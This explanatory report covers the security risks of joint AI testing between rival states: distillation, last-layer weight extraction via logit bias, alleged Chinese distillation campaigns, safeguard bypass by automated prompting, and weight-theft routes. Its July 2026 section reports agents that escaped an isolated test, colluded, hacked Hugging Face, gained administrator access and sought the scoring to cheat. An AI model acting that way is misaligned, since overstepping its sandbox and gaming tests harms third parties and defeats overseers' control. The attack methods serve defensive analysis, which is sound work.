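# Espionage and security concerns about joint AI testing between rival states

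## What is joint AI testing, and what do testers get to see?

In joint AI testing, bodies from two or more states evaluate an AI model and share the model, the test materials, the work or the results. The tests look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Britain and the United States tested an American model together in 2024. Some researchers and officials want rival states, above all the United States and China, to do the same, because a dangerous model in one country can do harm in the other. The usual security objection is that a foreign government's testers might copy the model, help to steal it, or learn what it can do. The strength of that objection depends first on what the testers get to see, which varies enormously between tests.

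### Models, queries and tests

A modern AI model is essentially a huge list of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer. The developer of an open-weight model posts them for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, so outsiders can only send the model inputs, called queries, and read its outputs through a service run by the developer or a partner. Specialists call this black-box access. It is typical of most outside evaluations, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders could assess AI companies.

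Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that screen prompts and responses. A tester who only asks for a weapon recipe therefore learns about these safeguards but little about what the model could provide without them. Red-teaming means attacking the safeguards as an adversary would. In 2026, four experts at Britain's testing institute tried to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times).

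Elicitation means bringing out the most that a model can do in a test, using prompts, tools and sometimes extra training. Some methods are very simple. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that telling a model to "think step by step" raised performance on many tasks. The paper adds that methods that raise test scores can also make a model more useful, so a state that shares them may be helping a rival to improve its own models.

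### How deep the access goes

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort testers' access into black-box, grey-box (some of the model's internal signals) and white-box (all of them). A finer scale, from no access to transfer of the model's weights, is more useful for questions of espionage.

A foreign government that relies only on published results can read the scores and descriptions that developers and their testers choose to publish, and no one has to grant it access.

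The next level of access is querying a released model. Anyone who can open an account can see the model's answers, with safeguards on and a limit on the number of queries per account. Charnock and colleagues consider this a poor basis for a safety test because the safeguards hide the model's full capabilities and the limits can leave too few answers for sound statistics. A rival state that can get an account already has this access.

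A developer can also let testers query an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. The tester may then see abilities that the public has not seen, and answers that the public version would refuse to give. Sometimes the developer also shows the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes while working towards an answer. This is still black-box access, and Charnock and colleagues think it keeps security strong because the tester sees nothing of the model's insides. They note, however, that a malicious evaluator could carry out a real cyberattack with the help of a version that never refuses. This access differs little technically from a public account, since the tester types into much the same kind of interface, but it is probably much more useful to a rival government because it gives an early look at unreleased models.

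A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. An ordinary user sees only the chosen token. A tester with grey-box access may also see the probabilities, usually as logarithms ("log-probabilities"), and so can estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without asking thousands of times and counting. Deeper access adds other internal signals, namely activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) and gradients (which show how a change in each weight would change the result). It also allows fine-tuning, in which testers train the model further on their own examples. This can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses.

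This access improves the tests but also exposes more about the model. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and Charnock and colleagues cite research in which activations and gradients helped outsiders recover some of a model's internal parameters. But a developer can provide even white-box access through an interface, which keeps the weights on its servers.

Testers can also work at the developer's premises, where the company controls the machines, can record what the visitors do, and can escort them around the building. But the visitors see things that no interface would show them. Bucknall and colleagues, writing about data centre inspections, warn that inspectors could learn details of the hardware and its vulnerabilities, and of the security systems on site. A visit may therefore protect the weights from being copied over a network while exposing the security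 measures that guard them.

At the highest level of access, the developer gives the tester a copy of the model's weights. The tester can then run the model without limit, retrain it, and make more copies, all without the developer seeing. The developer has no practical way to take the model back. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the same access.

What testers learn also depends on what the developer tells them and how long they have access to the model. A developer may describe its training data, its own test results and the design of its filters, or it may say almost nothing. The Star reported that researchers at the British institute do not receive information about how the top models are trained. Shorter access makes testing less thorough, though it also gives a spy less to work with. The institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, according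 to Charnock and colleagues, while the European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

### Four activities under one name

People use "joint testing" for activities that have little in common from a security officer's point of view.

Two governments can agree on what to test for, how to score it, and what result should cause alarm without giving each other any models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes this kind of cooperation, in which the two countries would exchange testing protocols and red-teaming techniques. Bucknall and colleagues also rate shared protocols among the easier subjects for rivals to cooperate on, provided that the protocols record what both sides already know. The risk grows when the two sides discuss elicitation, or tests for cyberattack and weapons skills,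 because these may draw on a state's own secrets.

Governments can also each run the same tests at home on their own country's models and compare whatever results they choose to share. Common software makes this easier. The international network of safety institutes, which does not include China, used two such toolkits in a pilot exercise, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. But each side has to take the other's figures largely on trust.

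Testing an open-weight model together removes that problem, because both teams can download the same file and check each other's work. Neither team gains any new access to the model, but each shows the other its tests and its skill at running them.

The last of the four activities, testing another state's closed model, is the only one that requires a developer to grant access. Most fears about espionage concern this activity. Bucknall and colleagues observe that such a joint exercise may give the partner privileged access to both the model and the systems that run the test, and that a hostile partner could compromise either.

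### Who does the testing

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, though some have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain announced the first in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. It cannot compel companies to do anything. It has about 100 staff, some from intelligence agencies, and £360 million of government money.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Its agreements with developers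 are all voluntary and allow for tests in classified settings. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on the coming US-Chinese talks, stresses that CAISI cannot block a release.

China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), began in February 2025 as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concluded that its main job is to represent China abroad. As of June 2025, it did not test models itself. Several of its members did, including the Beijing academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, though Singer and colleagues found the quality of that work hard to judge. A year later, Asia Society still saw no Chinese body with clear authority to evaluate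 the most advanced models, so it is not obvious which one the United States would contact to arrange a joint test.

### The test of OpenAI's o1

In December 2024, for example, the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's model o1 before its public release. They ran two separate sets of tests, and the teams helped each other improve the methods and interpret the findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The tests covered cyberattack skills, biology, and software and AI development.

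For many of the tests, the institutes ran the model as an agent. Their software sent it a task and a list of tools, turned its reply into a command, ran the command in a sealed-off virtual machine, and sent back the result for the next step. The institutes only needed to be able to query the model to do this. The version they tested did not yet have all the safeguards of the public one, and it made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output. Staff ran trial tasks, read through the results, adjusted the prompts, and added simple ways to recover from errors before rerunning the full set. This process is called elicitation, and most of it consists of fixing such problems. Staff expected users to find further improvements after release, so the scores are better read as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

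On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 percent within ten attempts, compared with 35 percent for the best older model in the comparison. The extra successes were in cryptography. Elsewhere, o1 was mostly level with the older models or somewhat behind.

Specialists from the National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, and from the government's cybersecurity agency reviewed transcripts of the American hacking tests. The British institute used 47 challenges of its own choosing, 32 of them privately developed. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that the institute did not publish its biology findings. None of this caused visible trouble between allies. If China took Britain's place, each side would have to assume that the other's intelligence services would study whatever the test produced.

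### Between Washington and Beijing

As of mid-November 2026, nobody appears to have reported a US-Chinese government test of a closed model. A secret test would leave no public trace, but the two governments' announcements suggest they are at a much earlier stage. Asia Society counted only one concrete understanding between them on AI, the 2024 affirmation that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November.

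US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said he expected the two sides to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would not give either side access to the other's models. Even so limited a plan may have been more an American hope than a shared one, since China's public summary did not list checks before release among the subjects. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted the omission on the eve of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

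Any step from there to testing a closed model would have to address three fears. The first is copying, in which testers use a model's answers to reproduce its abilities, for instance by training another model on those answers (distillation). The second is theft of the model's weights. The third is capability mapping, in which a state works out what its rival's models can and cannot do.

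## Could testers copy a model by questioning it?

Testers who can only query a model cannot download it, but they can save its answers and use them to train another model. This is called distillation, and it produces an imitation with some of the original's abilities. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of already doing this on a very large scale through accounts on public services. A joint test would usually involve far fewer questions, but a small set of well-chosen answers can teach a model a great deal, so the content of the answers may matter more than their number.

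### How distillation works

Developers routinely distil models, mostly their own, to make smaller versions that cost less to run. A "teacher" model supplies answers, and a "student" model learns from them. The student is usually already capable because it has learned from a vast amount of text, and distillation adds skills to it.

The developer decides which skills it wants and writes prompts that call for them, such as programming problems. It sends the prompts to the teacher, saves the answers, and discards the bad ones, for instance programs that fail their tests. It then trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's weights to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

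$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, $N$ for the number of saved exchanges, and $x_i$ for the prompt in exchange $i$. The teacher's answer to that prompt is $T_i$ tokens long, $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of that answer, and $y_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The probability that the student assigns to the teacher's token, given the prompt and the answer so far, is $p_\theta(\dots)$. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student assigns it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. Training to reduce the loss therefore makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's answers.

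The formula uses only a list of prompts and the teacher's answers, not the teacher's weights. Anyone with query access can collect such a list.

How much the student learns depends on what the answers contain. Alpaca, a cheap early example from 2023, was trained on 52,000 outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3 and picked up its style more than its abilities. Answers that spell out the reasoning teach more, because the student learns to predict each step in solving the problem.

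### Recovering the actual weights

Testers could also try to copy a model more literally, by using its answers to work out its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this for one layer in each of two commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

The researchers attacked the model's last layer, which turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list is called the model's width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while a model's width is typically a few thousand, so the 100,000 scores are determined by only a few thousand numbers. Once an attacker has collected the scores for more prompts than the width, each new set of scores is a weighted sum of earlier sets, and the point where this begins reveals the width. When the researchers tested the method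 on Pythia, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the number of independent sets stopped growing at 2,048. The same scores also reveal the layer's weights, except for a mixing of the internal numbers that the attack cannot undo.

Commercial services did not show users all the scores. OpenAI's service showed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias that made chosen tokens more likely. The researchers used the bias to lift four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a fixed fifth token, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary.

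With OpenAI's permission, the researchers extracted the last layer of its small models ada and babbage for $4 and $12. They also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed that both widths were correct. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not do so, to protect the weights. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. As one defence, the researchers suggest stopping users from combining the bias with log-probabilities, since having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper.

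Learning a single layer does not give testers a working copy of the model. In March 2024, Carlini and colleagues expected no immediate practical consequences from learning that layer and saw no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it. Someone may find a better method, but a rival that wants a model's abilities has little reason to wait for one, because distillation already works without the weights. Stealing the weights from the developer's computers is a separate risk.

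### What American companies and agencies allege

Accusations of distillation became prominent in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that could compete with American ones at a fraction of the cost. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Michigan Public (2026). A year later, three American developers gave details. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of OpenAI's models automatically and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

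The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic does not sell access to its model Claude in China, but it said that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. The companies mostly gained access through services that resell it and spread the traffic over many accounts.

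All three wanted Claude's strongest skills, such as programming, using software tools and reasoning through a task. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an already completed answer, because this kind of text teaches a student model the most. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. A developer can use such grades for reinforcement learning, in which the student makes its own attempts and training favours those that score well. The student then learns from Claude's judgement without copying its wording.

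Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a smaller case in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 12 February 2026. According to SecurityBrief Asia, someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its full reasoning instead of the summary users normally see. Google said its systems detected the activity in real time and protected the reasoning.

On 23 April the White House took up the complaint in a memorandum to government departments, NSTM-4 (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" with tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He promised to share information with the companies and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. The Chinese embassy in Washington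 called the accusations "pure slander" (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory (AA26-251A), *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. It alleges that the six extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges, starting no later than the end of 2024. It also alleges that the Chinese government probably knew, and describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

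### How strong the evidence is

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies, but it did not publish the records. It also has a commercial interest, and it used the disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Still, several companies and agencies report the same pattern, and the activity Anthropic describes is hard to explain as ordinary use. Anthropic said that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

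The advisory is less careful about dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 appeared in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but they do not explain the dates.

It is even harder to establish how much the campaigns helped than whether they took place. Just Security notes that the gain is difficult to measure from outside and probably varies with the skill, the model and the laboratory. The American government has described the gain in different ways. The September advisory credits distillation with much shorter development times and lower costs. The April memorandum, as quoted by Asia Times, conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Kratsios added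 that the companies were building on "fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Both descriptions could be true, since a distilled model can perform worse than the original and still have cost much less to make. DeepSeek's own report on its V4 model, which Uren cites, put it three to six months behind the best models.

These allegations already affect the politics of joint testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who expects Washington and Beijing to share testing methods, has also threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models, KEYT reports. A bill that would authorise such sanctions passed a House committee in April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The sanctions could apply to the same laboratories whose models a joint test would cover. For this reason, the earlier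 Just Security article, which argues for putting DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on an American trade blacklist, proposes an exception for talks on AI safety.

### How a test compares in volume

Suppose a foreign institute asks an American model 1,000 questions, ten times each, to measure how often the model succeeds. The test would be trivial in volume, with 10,000 exchanges, or 1/1,600 of the 16 million that Anthropic counted.

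But safety institutes also test models as agents, as they did with o1. If an institute ran 200 long agent tasks ten times each, at a million tokens per run, the test would use 2 billion tokens, the same order of magnitude as the figure in the advisory. At 100 steps per run, it would also involve 200,000 exchanges, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

The token count overstates how much of the model's own writing the testers would get. It also includes the instructions and the output of the model's commands, and it often counts the same text many times, since the testers' software may resend the whole history at every step. If the model wrote a tenth of the total, the testers would have 200 million tokens of its work, which is still a lot of training material.

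The number of queries is a poor guide to how much a copier gains. Carlini and colleagues needed up to 20 million queries, more than in all the campaigns that Anthropic described, to extract the last layer of ada, a small model. By contrast, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, sharply improved the reasoning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by training it on only 1,000 questions together with a Gemini model's reasoning and answers. Its score on a mathematics contest, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, rose from 27 to 50 percent. The team had picked the 1,000 examples from 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on all 59,000 gave 53 percent, while training on 1,000 picked at random gave only 37. The contest has just 30 problems, so small differences mean little, but the rise from 27 to 50 percent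 means that the model solved seven more problems.

| Set of answers | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| MiniMax's alleged campaign (Anthropic) | over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI's alleged campaign (Anthropic) | over 3.4 million |
| Hypothetical test: 200 agent tasks, 10 runs each, 100 steps per run | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek's alleged campaign (Anthropic) | over 150,000 |
| Attempt to extract Gemini's reasoning (Google) | over 100,000 |
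| Hypothetical test: 1,000 questions, 10 answers each | 10,000 |
| Training set for s1 | 1,000 |

So even the smaller of the two hypothetical tests contains as many distinct questions as the s1 training set, but the testers' government would not necessarily gain as much. The Qwen model probably knew most of the mathematics beforehand and learned from the examples to reason at greater length. Chinese developers now have their own reasoning models, and another 1,000 worked mathematics problems would add little. A thousand worked answers would probably be more useful in a field where the American model is well ahead, and tests for dangerous abilities concentrate on such fields, for instance finding flaws in software.

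Test results also show which answers were right and which agent runs succeeded. A developer distilling a model would otherwise have to sort the good outputs from the bad itself, and the s1 result suggests that good sorting matters more than a large number of answers.

### Which kinds of access help a copier most

A model's visible reasoning is probably the most valuable thing a tester could take away. The campaign against Gemini targeted it, and Anthropic says DeepSeek and later Moonshot AI also tried to obtain it. Testers have a good reason to want it too, since it may show why a model failed a task or whether the model noticed it was being tested.

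Log-probabilities make each answer more informative because the student can learn to match the teacher's whole pattern of likely tokens, which usually takes fewer examples. They also made the attack on the last layer cheap, although Carlini and colleagues showed that a slower version works without them if the service still allows logit bias.

Testers who can fine-tune a model can alter it before they question it to make a copy. For example, they could train it to write out its reasoning in full, then save what it writes. The altered model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can at least see what the testers did to it.

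A student model could learn dangerous skills directly from the answers of a version without safeguards. The White House memorandum says that the campaigns used jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Official testers with an unrestricted version would not need to jailbreak it. Anthropic warns that models distilled from Claude are unlikely to keep its safeguards, and a model distilled from an unrestricted version would have no safeguards to copy.

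MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude suggests that early access matters too. A tester who gets a model weeks before its release could start collecting answers before anyone else. This advantage is short if the developer releases the model as planned, but lasts much longer if the developer decides to keep the model private, perhaps because of the test.

### What a developer can limit

The alleged campaigns depended on disguise, but official testers in a joint test would use accounts in their own names. The developer can therefore agree on a plan with them, record every query, cap the number of tokens and end the session if the prompts stray from the plan.

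Distillation would be harder to recognise from the prompts alone. Anthropic lists the warning signs as huge volume in a few areas, repetitive prompts, and a focus on the skills most useful for training. An automated test of hacking skills looks much the same, apart from the volume. The testers could also run an honest test and keep the answers.

Some limits protect the model better than others. Asking each question once instead of ten times cuts the number of exchanges by 90%, but s1 suggests that the student model would lose little, since most of what is removed is repetition. The testers would also get a much rougher estimate of how often the model succeeds. Hiding the reasoning, or letting a few people read it at the developer's offices without taking copies, would probably protect the model more. The developer can also switch off log-probabilities and the bias setting for tests that do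 not need them. All these measures weaken the test, because the testers see less of what the model can do and why.

In the September advisory, the agencies advise companies that suspect distillation to "subtly alter responses" to make the copied answers less useful. If a developer did this to foreign testers, the test would be invalid because the testers would not be measuring the real model. Even if no developer did, Chinese testers who had read the advisory would have reason to doubt any reassuring result. A joint test would need a promise that the testers get the same answers as anyone else, and preferably some way to check.

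### The terms that two rival companies drew up

OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly, and each would gain from copying the other's model, yet in mid-2025 each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards on its own models so that they would not interrupt the tests. The companies published the results that August.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed formalizing their tests of each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they came close to an agreement, and 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news service, gave the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The draft agreement was to be legally binding. Each company could query models that the other already sold, but not unreleased ones, and would guarantee not to keep the other's data. They had not signed it when the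 report appeared. OpenAI has since said that it is working on safety with both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Testing only released models and deleting their answers are sensible ways to guard against copying. The first rule gives a rival no head start, and the second leaves it nothing to train on. Governments could adopt the first rule easily, because the developer decides which models to offer. But it would rule out tests before release, when a warning is most useful.

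The ban on keeping data would be much weaker between Washington and Beijing. A company that broke a binding contract would risk a lawsuit, and employees who knew might reveal it. But neither state could count on a court to enforce such a promise against the other, and neither could search the other's computers for saved answers. If a Chinese model later suspiciously resembled the tested model, American officials would have to prove that it had learned from the test and not from the millions of exchanges they say Chinese companies have already collected.

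## Could testing access lead to theft of the model itself?

Testers who query a model see only its answers, which do not contain the weights. Stealing the weights requires breaking into the computers that hold them or getting a person with access to copy them. A joint test therefore raises the risk of theft only if it makes one of these easier, for instance by giving testers an account on the developer's network or a copy of the model to keep.

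### What thieves would gain

Distillation produces an imitation, while thieves who take the weights get the model itself, with all its abilities, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Thieves who obtain a model's weights also skip the cost of training. The standard study of the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights* by the American research institute RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves would need only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights.

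Unreleased models are probably the most attractive target, as the Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues. A safety test before release would cover these same models.

### How long the copying would take

Weights take up a lot of space, which makes them slow to move over a narrow connection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Over a connection that carries one megabyte a second, the copying time is

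$$t = \frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 12\ \text{days}$$

A text channel is far slower. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, or roughly two bytes, so a model that writes 100 tokens a second sends about 200 bytes a second. A terabyte would take about 158 years at that rate. Even this assumes the thieves have already planted a program inside the developer's system that reads the weights and hides them in the replies.

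RAND's estimate was much shorter, saying that a limit of 100 tokens a second would probably stretch the theft to "months". That would be possible only if the model were far smaller or the thief used many channels. At 200 bytes a second, a thief could take only about 3 gigabytes in six months. A thousand channels running at once would cut 158 years to about 58 days.

Thieves may not need the whole terabyte. RAND points out that models still work fairly well with only four bits per weight, which halves the size. Many models consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, so a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. Together, these savings would leave 125 gigabytes, which would take a day and a half to transfer at one megabyte a second and about 20 years over the single text channel.

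These times depend on the developer keeping the connection slow. At a gigabyte a second, which is ordinary inside a data centre, the full terabyte takes 17 minutes to transfer. A terabyte also fits on a drive a visitor could carry in a pocket.

### Routes that a test could open

RAND listed 38 ways to attack an AI developer, drawing on past break-ins and interviews with 32 experts. Most are unrelated to testing, but a joint test could make several of the attacks easier.

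Testers may need accounts or network links. RAND warns that outside auditors can have privileged access to internal networks, which an attacker could use as a starting point. This could happen even if the testers are honest. In 2013, for example, hackers got into the American retailer Target by first breaking into a heating and air-conditioning contractor that had access to Target's network.

Something similar but much less serious happened to an AI tester in 2026. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates models for developers, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used about $600,000 worth of model time over three weeks. In May, other attackers searched its systems for weaknesses, possibly to gain access to the most advanced models. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, although a mistake had left some outputs of sensitive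 models exposed.

The stolen key gave the thieves only query access to public models, so no weights were at risk. But METR missed the theft for weeks, partly because its normal work produces heavy traffic and strange errors. A developer trying to spot an intruder during a large joint test would have the same difficulty.

Testers' own software is another possible route to theft. If it runs on their machines and only sends queries, as an agent test can, it has no access to the weights. Software that runs beside the weights is much riskier, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly developed infrastructure. Even a tool that seems limited can leak all the weights. RAND gives the example of code that reads one weight at a time, which someone can run repeatedly. RAND also says that many popular tools for studying a model's internals give users full access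 to the weights. White-box testing through an interface therefore protects the weights only if the interface restricts testers to a short list of safe operations.

Visits bring people closer to the machines, which they could then tamper with. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners once installed keystroke recorders at a Japanese bank's London office, and RAND found a USB cable on sale for $180 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A visitor who sits at a terminal in a meeting room has far fewer opportunities to tamper with equipment than one who walks through the data centre.

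A visit is more likely to reveal how to build a good model than to give away the model itself, because visitors can remember how a developer solved a problem but cannot memorise a terabyte of data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND study, notes that such know-how can leak through conversations and visible screens. This know-how is valuable because between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

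Contact with staff could help an intelligence service find someone to recruit. RAND notes that recruiters often start with a professional relationship, hide whom they work for, and tailor their story to each person's beliefs. A joint test would introduce foreign officials to the people who run the model and might reveal who has access to the weights. But a spy can also meet these people at a conference, so the test would mostly save the intelligence service time.

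The most direct route to theft is through a copy of the weights kept at the testing site. RAND stresses that one badly guarded copy can undo good security everywhere else. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download, without having to break into Meta.

### How well developers guard their weights

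RAND's study also set out five security levels, which people in the field still use. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, a log of all visitors |
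| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Few copies, narrow interfaces, checks on staff |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, no personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

A foreign government's tester with an account or a desk at the developer's offices has some of an employee's access, which SL3 is meant to handle, but may also have help from a state's hackers. A developer would probably need at least SL4 for tests that give this kind of access.

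In 2024, RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5, its highest security level, and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years. It also considered protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable states infeasible. Its experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best ones.

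There is little public evidence of how far developers have come since. In *Security*, an undated talk given after the RAND study, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but she stressed that companies do not publish this. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview of current work, describes a task force turning SL5 into a standard companies could adopt. It adds that companies' security teams want better protection but are trying not to slow development.

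If Thiergart's estimate is still roughly right, a determined state might be able to steal weights without testing access. That makes the extra risk from a test look smaller. It also means many developers are not ready to receive testers they must treat as hostile.

### The break-in of July 2026

A test can lead to a security breach even when no foreigner takes part. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, with some safeguards off, on machines that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

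OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

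According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI did not report any theft of weights. It shut down the research models involved, moved their weights into restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations, and began replacing the encryption keys.

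One of OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised an alert on 27 June, during an earlier run of the same test, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run. The break-in at Hugging Face ended on 13 July and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

This is only indirect evidence about the theft of weights, since the agents had a different goal. But it shows that a test environment can be a weak point in a developer's security. To measure a model's full hacking ability, testers remove safeguards, give it tools, and let it try thousands of actions that would look like an attack anywhere else. Foreign testers would add the risk that someone designs the tasks to target the developer's own systems.

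OpenAI has since restricted outgoing connections, put high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network isolation, and begun building tools to shut tests down quickly. These measures would also make theft harder, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

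### Defences

Limits on outgoing data are probably the most useful defence, because they work even if an attacker gets in. RAND describes a server that lets approved researchers run any code they like on the model's weights but sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out a terabyte would take about 285 years. To leave a wide safety margin, RAND recommends assuming the weights are at least ten times smaller than they are. A tenfold reduction would still leave about 28 years. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt legitimate work.

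A joint test is easier to restrict than a company's daily research. It is short, the developer knows in advance what the testers want to do, and most results are small. A table of scores, for example, takes a few kilobytes. Full transcripts of long agent runs are much larger, so the testers might have to read them on site.

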